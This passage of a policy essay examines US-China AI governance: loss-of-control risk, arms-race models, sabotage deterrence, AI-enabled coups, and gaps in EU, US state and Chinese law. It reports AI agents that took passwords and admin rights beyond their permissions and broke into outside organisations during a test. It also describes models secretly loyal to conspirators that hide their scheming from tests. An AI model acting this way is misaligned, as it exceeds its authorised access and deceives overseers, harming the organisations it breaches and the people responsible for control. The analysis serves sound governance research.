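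Chinese leaders have since spoken openly about the danger. At the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control," according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

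Loss of control can be taken seriously without being the first subject of US-China cooperation. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China shortly before the May summit to make the American case about loss of control. Yet Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects cooperation to begin with the misuse of AI in hacking and biology, which both governments already recognise as a risk, and lists loss of control only as a possible addition.

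The incidents are also relevant to Sharadin's objection that extreme power may serve most goals no better than moderate power. OpenAI's agents sought passwords, administrator rights and one another's help for the sake of a test score, which supports the idea that a system with a narrow goal may seek more access than its developer gave it. But the agents sought only what seemed useful for the test, so their behaviour doesn't show that such a system would try to take over a country.

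Uuk and colleagues judged active loss of control only "weakly plausible", but their judgement covered systems up to mid-2025, before any of these incidents. The newer evidence makes the early steps, unauthorised action and late detection, hard to doubt. Nobody has observed the last step, a system that people can't stop, but it remains possible. This is enough to support the first premise, which is only that loss of control *can* begin in these programs.

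### What restrictions on access do inside a developer

The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of a third-party regime. Even so, some measures that companies adopt against outsiders also affect what happens inside the exempt programs. Better security for the weights is one example. Filters built to stop human hackers are another, because they can also stop a misaligned agent if staff leave them on.

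Deciding which models are too dangerous for outsiders requires testing how much harm each model could do if misused. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all running such tests when their incidents occurred. A regime that called for more of these tests would give developers more chances to notice misaligned behaviour before release, but testers would also more often instruct a powerful model, with its filters off, to break into something. Unless containment also improved, controls on third parties could slightly increase the danger inside the exempt programs.

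The two governments could fix this by agreeing on how developers must contain such tests. The rule would be modest and put a fairly small burden on developers, but it would go beyond a third-party regime because it would bind the exempt programs. The talks have already moved some way toward this with the plan to share testing methods, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to cover AI reliability failures as well as hacking and weapons.

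The two governments cannot use their incident channel to share a warning until the developer has detected the incident. OpenAI did not know for twelve days that its models were behind the activity, so during that time Washington could not have learned this from OpenAI or passed it on to Beijing.

### What acting at the source would require

A third-party regime can prevent some later losses of control by people who steal or download a model, and it can improve security inside a developer as a side effect. Whether holding back outsiders would also make the leading developers more careful depends on how they compete with one another. But the regime gives nobody the authority to decide whether a developer's internal system is safe to use, or to make the developer stop.

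Stix and colleagues recommend measures that would take effect earlier. Developers would test a system for scheming before staff used it, and limit who could use it and for what. One body inside the company would decide on internal deployment and another would monitor it. The company would tell selected government agencies what its internal systems could do, and work with those agencies to plan for emergencies. These measures might fail against a system that could hide its scheming during the tests, and they rely heavily on the developer to police itself.

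They would still have had something to act on in the OpenAI case. A monitoring team with authority to halt a test could have done so on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

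## Racing and abuse of power among the exempt programs

A third-party regime sets no limits on the exempt programs, but it can still change how they behave. It affects how many rivals they have, how much they keep secret and who else can use their systems. Whether they become more careful or less depends mostly on the rivals that remain.

### How fewer competitors could lower the risk

The more groups can build a dangerous system, the more likely it is that at least one of them is reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. Several of these programs dismissed safety concerns. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a reckless group might finish first. A regime that denied such groups chips and stolen weights would take them out of the race.

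This benefit is probably small now. Only about ten organisations can afford to compete at the frontier, and most of the 72 were never likely to. The benefit would grow if costs fell far enough for smaller groups to catch up.

A leading company with fewer pursuers may also spend longer testing its newest model if it doesn't expect a thief to launch a copy next month. The security that keeps thieves out also makes it harder for a misaligned system to send out its own weights. An escaped copy would need suitable chips, and it would have fewer places to run undetected if the regime tracked who owned them. But an AI system can do harm elsewhere without moving its weights, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

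### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by skimping on safety.

Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

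A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution gains as much as the difference in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a fifth of that difference if μ is 5. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it given the others' choices.

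### Two teams and five

In one case, two bitter rivals (e = 1) race with μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues think this lack of knowledge is close to the real situation, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

Each team starts with a one in two chance of winning. Winning is worth s to a team, where s is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, and losing is worth nothing. If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point, so it gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now a point more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.01 × ½. A team therefore benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above one half. Both teams cut safety until s falls to one half, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

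With five teams, the gain from cutting safety is the same, but each team would have won without the cut only one time in five. The expected loss from the cut falls to 0.01 × ⅕, so the teams keep cutting until s is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. More rivals make a team more reckless because its own AI is less likely to be the one that fails. For n teams, s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

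The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

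Hostility between rivals affects the risk here about as much as the number of rivals does. If everyone's capability is known, going from five bitter rivals to two lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, and halving the hostility between those two lowers it to 42%. A regime that removed outsiders but left the United States and China more hostile to each other could lose much of the reduction in risk it had achieved.

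The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it can't win otherwise. If everyone's capability is known, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up. The leader's safety level equals the capability gap between the two teams divided by their enmity, e, so the danger is greatest when the teams are close in capability.

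### When removing teams helps

In most versions of the model, fewer teams means less danger. The exception is a race where capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

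However, a third-party regime removes the teams that are behind, rather than teams at random. Suppose five bitter rivals know one another's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.8 for the top two and 0.3 for the other three. The gap at the top is 0.1, so the winner's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Eliminating the three weak teams changes neither figure. The closest competitor of a leading American developer is another American developer or a Chinese one, and the regime exempts them all. In this model, the regime makes the race less dangerous only if it removes a team that had a real chance of winning or changes what the leaders believe about one another.

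The model's teams choose only once, so they can't slow down after a warning or respond when a rival cheats. Disaster can happen only at the end of the race, though a real system might cause one in training. Enmity is capped at 1, which excludes a government that would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph. Safety is purely a disadvantage, whereas real customers pay for reliable products. No outsider misuses the AI, so the model omits the main benefit of a third-party regime. Its percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk of disaster, but they aren't estimates of real risk.

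### Why two rivals can still race hard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so the comparison between the two cases is more informative than either number.

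The laboratories race because each one gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Each races harder when there are more of them, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues, but three are enough for a very fast race.

Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. A third-party regime calls for secrecy, which protects the leader's prize and so encourages racing. This is a poor reason to publish an AI model that could help terrorists, and real publication is slower and less complete than in Gan's model. Advocates of the regime should still account for this drawback of secrecy.

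Two selfish rivals might hold back from racing even without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if the danger is low, while only restraint can last if it is high. At levels in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

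Restraint becomes harder if a firm can hide its internal systems until it deploys them, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the older model, knowledge makes racing more dangerous because the teams can't respond to what they learn and can only use it to judge how much risk they need to take. When firms can respond, they can answer a rival's cheating only if they notice it, and secrecy makes that harder. Secrecy is therefore safer only if the rivals have no hope of restraining each other.

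*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind tended more strongly to choose unsafe development over safe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. People playing a simplified game have far less at stake than a government or a company, so this is modest evidence about how either would behave. If the result carries over, a larger American lead would give American developers more time to be careful, but it would also give Chinese developers more reason to take risks.

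### Whether the lead is worth the exemption

Bessent justified limiting the protocol by saying that the United States must keep its lead and not stifle innovation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes this kind of reasoning, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that governments give up safety rules for benefits they won't get.

The first is a lasting lead. Abiri, a law professor, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, he sees little point in permanently giving up safety to extend it. His opponents could reply that a short lead might become a lasting one once AI systems do most AI research, since whoever automates that research first could pull away. Nobody has observed this yet, but leading developers are planning for it.

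Governments also expect faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that some companies say good governance streamlines their work. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness. A rule that delayed a developer's best system by a year would probably cost more than a typical pollution standard.

Finally, they expect greater national security. Abiri thinks deregulation helps hostile states spread propaganda, makes biological weapons accessible to more people and, in the long run, leads to AI that nobody can control. A third-party regime partly answers his objection about biological weapons, because it keeps safeguards against terrorists, but his objection about control still applies in full.

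### Secret and military programs

An exemption could also move dangerous work to where fewer people can see it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the American government is building closer ties with private laboratories without buying them. The government first asks for information about their models, then gains a say over who may use them, and may eventually depend on them for classified military and intelligence work. The article cites reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

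If the United States tells China that a model is too dangerous for outsiders and then uses it against Chinese networks, Chinese officials have good reason to see the restriction as a way to keep a weapon. According to the Cairo Review, mixing safety with rivalry in this way is likely to produce "more mutual insecurity" and push both governments to bring their laboratories closer to the state. A classified program has fewer outside testers, and its staff risk prosecution if they warn the public. Rivals also find restraint harder to sustain when progress is hidden, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

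Both governments have reasons not to take over their AI laboratories. The Chinese laboratories depend on private investment, commercial customers and open research networks, and a state takeover could drive away their best engineers. In the United States, a takeover would raise difficult legal questions about ownership and compensation. The more likely result is a private company that does a growing amount of classified work. Its public work might meet every safety rule while its riskiest work is classified.

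A third-party regime would contribute to this shift but probably wouldn't be the main cause, because armed forces want these systems anyway. But it would give officials a respectable reason to restrict who can see a model, without requiring them to replace the outside scrutiny they remove.

### False assurance

Official approval can make people less careful if it covers less than they think. Under a third-party regime, a developer might pass inspections of its security, its customer checks and its model's refusals to help with weapons. Ministers, investors and the developer's own staff could then assume that the model was safe in general, even though nobody had checked whether the developer could control it.

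Nobody seems to have measured this effect for frontier AI, and the closest evidence is theoretical. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that doesn't address how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Even a rule that made every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the usual share, would lower the chance of catastrophe in the model only from 75% to 53.6%.

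A fall of 21 percentage points is well worth having, but it could give officials false assurance if they treat the remaining 53.6% as settled. A certificate that clearly stated what the inspectors had not examined would reduce this problem, though a company has little reason to advertise those gaps.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer the most developed answer to what would restrain the exempt programs. Their strategy combines staying competitive, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, and mutual threats of sabotage between the great powers. They call these threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

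The argument is that if one country were about to build a superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would expect that country either to dominate them or to lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, so they would rather stop the project than wait. They could begin with spying and covert interference with training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally damage the data centres physically. A government that expected this response would hesitate to build one.

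In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own, should trigger sabotage. Intelligence recursion is also one of the most likely ways for a developer to lose control. So MAIM, unlike a third-party regime alone, would at least threaten an exempt program with sabotage for the most dangerous thing it could do.

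### Whether deterrence can stand in for oversight

Nuclear deterrence works partly because both sides would recognise a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no equally clear event to respond to. A developer can go from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them in many small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Attackers also can't be sure that sabotage would work, since a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

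The threat of sabotage might not be believable either. A 2018 American nuclear policy review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might prefer to risk American dominance rather than launch one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack because of a misreading. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says that poor intelligence could lead a government to miss a real advance, or to sabotage ordinary work that it mistook for a threat.

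Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Governments already spy on each other's AI programs and prepare cyberattacks. They think it would be safer to agree on what provokes a response and to escalate in steps. Deterrence also does not need an exact line. Nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the US government has never said exactly how it would respond. They also cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

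This answers the complaint about red lines well, but the complaint about observation less well. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself took twelve days to realise that its models were responsible. A foreign intelligence service would have had to understand those models better than the company running them. A large program of automated research would be easier to see than one rogue test, but a spy who knew it existed still wouldn't know whether its systems were misaligned.

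Sabotage is also less precise than inspection, which can require a developer to halt one test, restore a safeguard or monitor an agent more closely. Sabotage mostly breaks things, and it might break the monitoring along with the training.

MAIM is also hard to combine with the nonproliferation policy proposed alongside it. Keeping weights from criminals requires strong security, but mutual sabotage works only if each superpower can still get into the other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A company could in principle keep out gangs while remaining vulnerable to a superpower, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it could keep out a superpower anyway. But a gang might find the weaknesses left open to a superpower.

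Some critics would drop the threats. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would leave no single moment worth a preventive attack. He wants the two countries to make their societies more resilient and promise not to attack each other's AI programs. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and doesn't try to restrict the pace of progress. Both plans might make war less likely, but neither would stop a developer from building a system it couldn't control.

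Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. They hope that fear of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections of each other's data centres. Those inspections would be oversight of the exempt programs, so deterrence might help bring oversight about, but relying on deterrence instead of oversight is dangerous.

### How a few people could seize power

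The people who command an exempt program could also deliberately misuse it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove an old protection against tyranny. Anyone who takes over a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and those people can refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would no longer need their consent.

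In one of the three ways they describe this could happen, the systems are openly loyal to a leader. A president might commission military AI that obeys even his illegal orders, then use it to replace the officers who would have objected.

An executive or a few engineers could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and to behave normally in tests. If the armed forces and ministries adopted that model, the conspirators would have agents throughout the state. If the model helped train its successors, it could also pass the loyalty on to them.

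The remaining route to a takeover is exclusive access to superhuman AI. A small group might have the only systems that surpass humans at planning strategy, breaking into networks, designing weapons and persuading people. The group could then use huge numbers of copies to seize power.

A group plotting to take over a country could fail because it needs physical force as well as intelligence, and factories, weapons and supply lines take time to build. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. The same reasoning applies to the plotters, though less strongly, because a group inside the government might already control the weapons and need AI only to replace the people who operate them.

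Rival developers are another obstacle to a conspiracy inside one company. As long as several companies have models of similar ability, the conspirators would face opponents with almost equally good tools. A secret loyalty built into a model would also have to survive testing and retraining by people who weren't part of the conspiracy. These obstacles are fairly strong today, but they would weaken if one program pulled far ahead or if AI took over most of the testing.

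An AI that follows orders to help with a coup may still be misaligned. The plotters would have to give their systems weapons, secrecy and authority, and they would remove many of the people who could have kept those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves.

### Whether restricting access makes this worse

A third-party regime lets fewer people use the strongest systems. This leaves fewer potential terrorists with access, but it can also exclude those who would resist a coup, such as courts, legislators, journalists and other countries. When the US government limited Mythos 5 to American users it had approved, it was itself one of the institutions that might need watching.

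The effect on abuse of power depends on who still has access to frontier AI. Denying terrorists a model that can design a pathogen doesn't weaken any check on government, but denying a legislature the means to examine the executive's AI could weaken one greatly. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities among several independent parties, make models refuse to help with a coup, and let auditors check models for secret loyalties. A government could do all of this and still deny terrorists access, but a rule that covers only third parties doesn't require these safeguards.

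Private companies have provided one check so far. Anthropic allowed the US government to use Claude for national security, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as being over who decides what counts as safe use, and predicts that the state will harden its position as it comes to depend on the models. A company's veto is a weak safeguard, because voters didn't choose its executives and those executives could be the ones planning to abuse power. Without the veto, though, the officials who want to use the system would decide alone how to use it.

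Some remedies for racing would make a seizure of power easier. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which usually lowers the chance of disaster in their model. But a single merged program would have no domestic rival able to expose a plot or oppose it with comparable systems. A common limit on speed would avoid this trade-off because it would ease the race while leaving several independent developers, but it would have to bind the exempt programs too.

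## Whether domestic law and voluntary restraint cover the exempt programs

A supporter of a third-party regime can reply that one agreement doesn't have to address every risk. The United States and China need each other's help against terrorists, but each can supervise its own developers through domestic law, and the developers have their own reasons to be careful. If these safeguards work, leaving the frontier programs out of an international agreement adds little risk.

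Exempting frontier programs from oversight can work only if domestic rules cover internal deployment, because loss of control would probably begin there. The rules also have to cover military and state programs, or the riskiest work can move there. Someone other than the developer has to check compliance, and someone has to be able to stop a dangerous project.

The main laws and voluntary commitments that might cover the exempt programs are the European Union's AI Act, three American state laws, China's rules on generative AI, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026.

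| Instrument | Does it reach internal deployment? | Does it reach military and state programs? | Who checks compliance? | Can it stop a dangerous project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lawyers disagree | Excludes military uses | The European Commission's AI Office | It can keep a model off the European market, but probably can't halt work abroad |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | State officials, mostly from the developer's own reports | No, it relies on fines |
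| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Partly, through the developer's safety framework | No | State officials, from the developer's own reports | No, it relies on fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Partly, through the developer's safety framework | No | Independent auditors, from 2028 | An audit can expose a danger but can't halt the work |
| China's generative AI rules | No | No | Chinese regulators | They can suspend a public service |
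| White House Accord | Yes, in principle | No, only companies signed it | Auditors whom the companies hire | No |

None of these instruments meets all four conditions, and none reaches a military program.

### Where the EU AI Act stops

The AI Act gives its regulator the most power. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers of the most capable models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, has said the office can also restrict a model's availability in Europe in extreme cases. She also noted that the Act excludes military uses (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

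The EU AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers a system that only the developer's own staff use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the provisions for and against coverage. Among those against, one exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. Another exempts systems that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development." The Act's preamble adds that a developer's duties don't apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

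Pistillo, of Apollo Research, thinks these exemptions are narrower than they look. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union," so the exemption for early development would end once staff began using the system for real work. He also argues that research aimed at better products isn't "scientific" research in the Act's sense. He compares this with EU chemicals law, which relaxes its rules for laboratory work on less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, but treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product research. On this reading, using an AI system to help build its developer's next commercial model is closer to the pilot plant work.

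The words "in the Union" are a problem for this argument because the leading developers do most of their work in California and China. Pistillo offers another argument, since the Act also applies where people in the EU use a system's output. An American company's internal system might fall under the Act if the system wrote software for European customers. That would be harder to argue for a system that only helped train its successor.

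When a developer does sell a model in Europe, the Act requires it to assess and reduce serious risks over the model's whole life, including its development. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, they should continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, but the developer makes that judgement first. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways.

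### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations happened during tests, so they are a good test case for the research exemption. The European Commission's panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel's 60 members include Hjalmar Wijk, who had examined the OpenAI agents' records on site.

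The AI Office had by then sent its first formal requests for information to leading developers around the world. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), noted that the inquiry raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

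In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report (relayed in Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission itself said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It also wanted to know whether the models had hit any organisation based in the EU.

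The companies' obvious defence is that they were testing, and several lawyers think the exemption protects them. But *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption for early development doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents reached real computers, although the company had meant to keep them in a simulated environment. If an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one, the Act starts to apply when containment fails. The prospect of a penalty might still make a developer build better containment, but no regulator would have checked it beforehand.

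The Commission's position also depends on which model was involved. Its argument is fairly strong for any model already on sale in Europe, because the developer's duties apply throughout the model's life. The Act is less likely to cover the unreleased prototype behind most of the activity at Hugging Face, although that was the more capable system. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

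If the Commission wins, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. OpenAI took in about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion. At that rate of sales, the largest possible fine would be about $800 million, or roughly what the company lost every six days. A ban on selling the model in Europe would hurt the company more, but it could still use the model in San Francisco.

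The inquiry has also been slow. Nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the Commission hadn't opened a formal case. The AI Office is small for the job. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. An investigation like this can make developers more careful next time, but it comes too late to interrupt a test that is going wrong.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use of" their frontier models. Pistillo contrasts this wording with the EU's rules, which don't mention internal use. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. The whistleblower protection could matter a great deal, since some OpenAI employees saw signs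 of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

However, the developer writes its own framework, and the statute defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and OpenAI's agents were mostly not trying to deceive people, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, which includes most military work.

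New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That maximum equals about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate. The shorter deadline also helps only after a developer notices an incident, and OpenAI took twelve days to notice one in July.

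Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An outside auditor could notice that a company had left its strongest monitoring off during a risky test, which a published framework might not reveal. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and yearly audits are infrequent for systems that developers replace every few months.

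### China's rules and federal action in the United States

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a system internally for a year without the measures applying to it.

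Chinese officials don't need an AI law to stop a company, though. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. China may well be able to shut down a private AI project faster than any other country, if its leaders knew about the danger and wanted to act. Neither condition is certain, and outsiders have no way to check how the government uses this kind of power.

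The federal government can also move quickly, as it did in June when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. But it has preferred agreements when dealing with how companies develop their models. The vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House presented its accord on September 29, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

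### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Its four layers are controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary for now. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord leaves room for later federal law.

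Even so, the accord, unlike a third-party regime, calls for checks inside the companies. A board required to review safety might have asked why OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite the early warnings.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company has until December 31 to set up an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor. Standards for the controls and reviews by the boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors will therefore start work before they have an agreed standard.

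A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Each company also hires its own auditor. That is normal in finance, but financial auditors follow detailed public standards and can be sued if they approve false accounts. Nobody has yet explained what an AI auditor must do after finding a serious danger, or whether the public would hear about it.

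### What Anthropic promised

In September, before the accord existed, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress sharply since the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do if it were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

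Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

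Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. They are the best check among the voluntary measures because they can examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Amodei wants the evaluators to verify the company's commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, while Anthropic still decides whether to stop a project.

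Amodei has also asked for laws that would bind his competitors. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government authority over powerful models. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) explains that outside assessors would test models above a set level of computing power, and the state could block or reverse their deployment. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed adding a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. A speed limit would take effect earlier than the state's power over deployment, which might come too late for a system that its developer already uses internally.

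Critics doubt that a company should set these terms. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A common limit on the pace of development would help preserve its lead. The limit may still be a good idea, but Anthropic's stake in it is a good reason for someone else to design and enforce it.

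Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Much therefore depends on how the company reaches that belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

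### OpenAI's pauses

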